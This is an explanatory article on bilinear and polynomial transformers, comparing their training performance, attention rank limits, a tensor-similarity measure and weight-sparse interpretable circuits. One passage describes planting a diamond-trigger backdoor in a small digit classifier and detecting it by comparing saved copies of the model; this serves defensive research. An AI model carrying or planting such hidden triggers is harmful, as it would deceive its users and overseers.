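Gated layers did well again in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). In models with 223 million weights, SwiGLU reached a loss of 1.806, compared with 1.865 for the standard layer. In 2024, *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* called SwiGLU the most widely used gated layer in recent large language models. The open models DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 all use it.

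*On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the bilinear layer as the simplest member of this family. SwiGLU differs from it only by applying an activation function, swish, to the first projection, but this matters for about half of all inputs. Swish turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03, while a bilinear layer leaves both numbers unchanged. The two layers therefore nearly agree when the first projection is large and positive, but differ greatly when it is large and negative. The design of current open models is a good reason to expect bilinear layers to train well, but those models can't be analysed as if they were polynomials.

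### A test with 500 million weights

Logan Riggs, an independent researcher and a senior author on *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained four models of about 500 million weights each on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Each model paired one of two feedforward layers (SwiGLU or bilinear) with one of two kinds of attention (softmax or bilinear), so that all four combinations were tested. He counted how many batches of text each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0, at which a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 5% on average.

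The fully polynomial pairing needed about 4% more batches than the standard one. Switching the feedforward layer made almost no difference, so the attention accounted for nearly all of the increase. Allowing for the weaknesses of the test, Riggs estimates that this kind of attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

That range is wide partly because he trained each model only once, so it is unclear how much of a 4% gap is chance. The models with bilinear attention also had about 10% more weights, because of the second set of queries and keys. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to weights times batches, so the polynomial model needed about 14% more compute, which is near the pessimistic end of his range. He tried to correct for the extra weights by training a model with differential attention, a published design that also has two sets of queries and keys. That model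 needed about twice as much training, which made him suspect his settings or a bug.

Speed is another uncertainty. Softmax attention ran much faster in practice because its software is highly optimised, but Riggs excluded this advantage by assuming that every model took the same time per batch.

At the size of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with 124 million weights, the polynomial versions did much worse. This comparison was probably unfair to them, because Riggs started from code that other people had tuned for softmax attention at exactly that size. He therefore doesn't take the result as a sign that the polynomial versions improve with scale. The same bias may remain in the comparison of larger models.

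His models were also not quite polynomials, because they divided each token's vector by its typical size and rescaled the queries and keys in a similar way. Dividing the token vectors does limited harm to an analysis of the feedforward layers. If a bilinear layer has no constants, dividing its input by s divides its output by s², which leaves the output's direction unchanged. The division matters more in attention, because each token has its own s, so dividing by s changes how much weight one token gets relative to another.

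Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison at a larger size or with several runs of each model. The nearest evidence is the conversion of the larger TinyLlama, but that kept softmax. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite Riggs's test when they write that bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones, but Riggs is a co-author, so this isn't independent support. His test is a reason to take polynomial language models seriously, but showing that they match ordinary transformers would require a proper study of how both improve with size.

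### Long texts and limited rank

Bilinear attention has one computational advantage over softmax, because the product of two matches is a single match between longer vectors. For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) match to give 5, and q′ = (2, 1) and k′ = (1, 4) match to give 6, so the product is 30. Multiplying every entry of q by every entry of q′ gives (2, 1, 4, 2), and doing the same with the keys gives (3, 12, 1, 4). The match between these two longer vectors is 6 + 12 + 4 + 8 = 30.

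If the original queries have d_h entries, the longer ones have d_h². The layer can then combine keys with values first, adding each token to a running table, and apply the queries afterwards. Softmax doesn't allow this change of order, because it divides each match by a total that depends on all of them. For a text of n tokens, the usual order takes about n²·d_h operations and the new one about n·d_h³, so the new one takes fewer when n is greater than d_h². With d_h = 128, a common size, the threshold is 16,384 tokens. (Riggs mistakenly gives 1,600.) At a million tokens, the new order would take about 60 times fewer operations.

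This advantage comes with a limit on the rank of the attention weights. For n tokens, the weights form an n × n table, and softmax can produce a table of any rank up to n. In bilinear attention the rank can't exceed d_h², however long the text is. The limit therefore matters only when the text is longer than d_h² tokens, which is also when the more efficient method becomes worthwhile. Nobody has shown how much the limit hurts performance on long documents, and Riggs's test didn't measure it.

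### Comparing two models exactly

Researchers who simplify a network or study how it changes in training need a way to tell whether two models do the same thing. Comparing outputs on test data can miss behaviour that the data never triggers, and comparing weights directly can make identical functions look different. For example, a bilinear unit computes the product x₁x₂ with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and also with the two vectors swapped, but the two lists of weights have a cosine similarity of 0.

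Tensor similarity, the measure that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in May 2026, compares the functions instead. For two polynomials f and g with one output each, it is

E[f(x)g(x)] / √(E[f(x)²] · E[g(x)²]),

where E is the average over random inputs whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One would normally have to estimate such an average by sampling. For polynomials it follows from the coefficients, because the average of any product of normal variables is known. For example, x₁² and x₂² have a similarity of ⅓, since E[x₁²x₂²] = 1 and E[x₁⁴] = 3. The similarity of x₁² and x₁x₂ is 0. A score of 1 means that one function is a positive multiple of the other, for every possible input.

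The guarantee is weaker for models with several layers. The whole polynomial has far too many coefficients to handle at once, so the method works through the network one layer at a time, using a few matrix products for each bilinear layer. This removes differences that come from reordering factors within a layer, but not across layers. For example, a two-layer network can compute x₁²x₂² by squaring x₁x₂ or by multiplying x₁² by x₂². The paper's layer-by-layer formula gives these two networks a similarity of 0, although they compute the same function. A score of 1 still proves that two deep models are equivalent, but equivalent models can also have a low score.

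The first test with a known answer was modular addition, in which a one-layer model learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The model first memorises its training examples, then much later suddenly starts getting new ones right. Earlier research had found that networks solve this task using waves of particular frequencies. Tensor similarity between saved copies of the model showed three stages: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the model kept reorganising itself after it reached perfect accuracy on new examples, and the frequencies confirmed this.

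A second test used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a specific trigger sets off. The researchers trained a one-layer model on house-number digits, then added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled them all 9. Afterwards, the diamond made the model answer 9 96% of the time, while its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separates copies of the model saved before the attack from those saved after it.

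| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without access to the trigger and traced it to the right digit. Comparing outputs worked better, but only for someone who already knew about the diamond. As a defence, tensor similarity requires a trusted copy of the model from before the attack, and it shows only that the response to 9 has changed, not what causes the change. Harmless retraining can also change a model a great deal. In another of the paper's experiments, adding ordinary 9s to the training data sharply shifted the same score.

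The third test used a very small language model, with two bilinear attention layers, no feedforward layers and 2.9 million weights. The model divided its final outputs by a single number computed from the first token, which kept it close to a polynomial. The researchers saved 101 copies of it during training and compared them. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions, while the other measures separated only the earliest copies from the rest. The researchers did not work out what the model learned at those transitions.

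### Still hard to interpret

Exact comparison is one way a language model can be "analysable from the weights", but it doesn't make the model readable. In 2026 Riggs wrote that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, and that even toy tasks were very difficult. He is one of the architecture's main advocates and works on it full-time, so his account is strong evidence about the current state of the field.

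The number of terms is one obstacle. Two bilinear attention layers give a polynomial of degree 25. The small language model above represents each input token as 256 numbers, and a polynomial of degree 25 in 256 variables can have about 3.5 × 10³⁵ terms, even for a one-token text. With 12 pairs of attention and feedforward layers, as in GPT-2 small, the degree can reach 10¹². Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, apparently ran into the same problem in 2022 when it tried to split ordinary networks into terms of increasing degree. Riggs accepts that the approach would fail for tensor transformers too. Any workable analysis has to use the layers as they are, so it is still difficult to say what the numbers between layers mean.

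Some results suggest that being polynomial helps with explaining single predictions. *Reading Why* (2026) describes a small polynomial text classifier that scores each word's contribution to the answer. It uses integrated gradients, which add up a word's effect along a path from an empty input to the real one. For a polynomial, a computer can calculate this sum exactly, so the word scores add up to the model's output. Replacing the bilinear layer with one that uses GELU barely changed accuracy (79.0% against 77.1%) but made the explanations worse. The top-ranked word could change the answer in 27% of cases instead of 45%, and the five lowest-ranked words, which should not matter, changed it in 11% instead of 2%. Agreement with words that people had marked as important fell from 0.53 to 0.46. The version with softmax attention trained too poorly for a fair comparison.

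*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that exact SHAP explanations, which are NP-hard to compute for ordinary neural networks, can be computed quickly for tensor trains. A tensor train writes a large array as a chain of small ones. A deep tensor transformer is instead a branching tree in which the same input appears many times, so the speed guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it.

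### Removing connections instead of activation functions

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a different restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They kept softmax and activation functions, but after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit can then read from and write to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

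The models learned to write Python code. For 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss.

The clearest circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a Python string, which must match the single or double mark that opened it. One unit in the first feedforward layer is active for either mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow all of them. Its four main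 components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections serve other purposes.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. The full model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

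These explanations carry a far larger penalty than the 4% in Riggs's test. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors work on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. For a fixed total size, making a model sparser also raises its loss. Larger models offer a better compromise, but the researchers have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

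The extra resources do seem to make the models easier to read, at least on small tasks. A bilinear layer has no activation function, so its interactions can be computed exactly, but every output depends on every pair of inputs, which makes the interactions far too numerous to read. A sparse model has few enough connections to trace, but nobody can compute its behaviour by algebra, so the researchers had to check their circuits by disabling parts of the network, which is an imperfect test. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand because these looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

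A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), suggests that the benefit extends beyond chosen examples. It explains a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. For existing dense models, Gao and colleagues have only preliminary results. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps to translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the dense model switched to the other mark. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.
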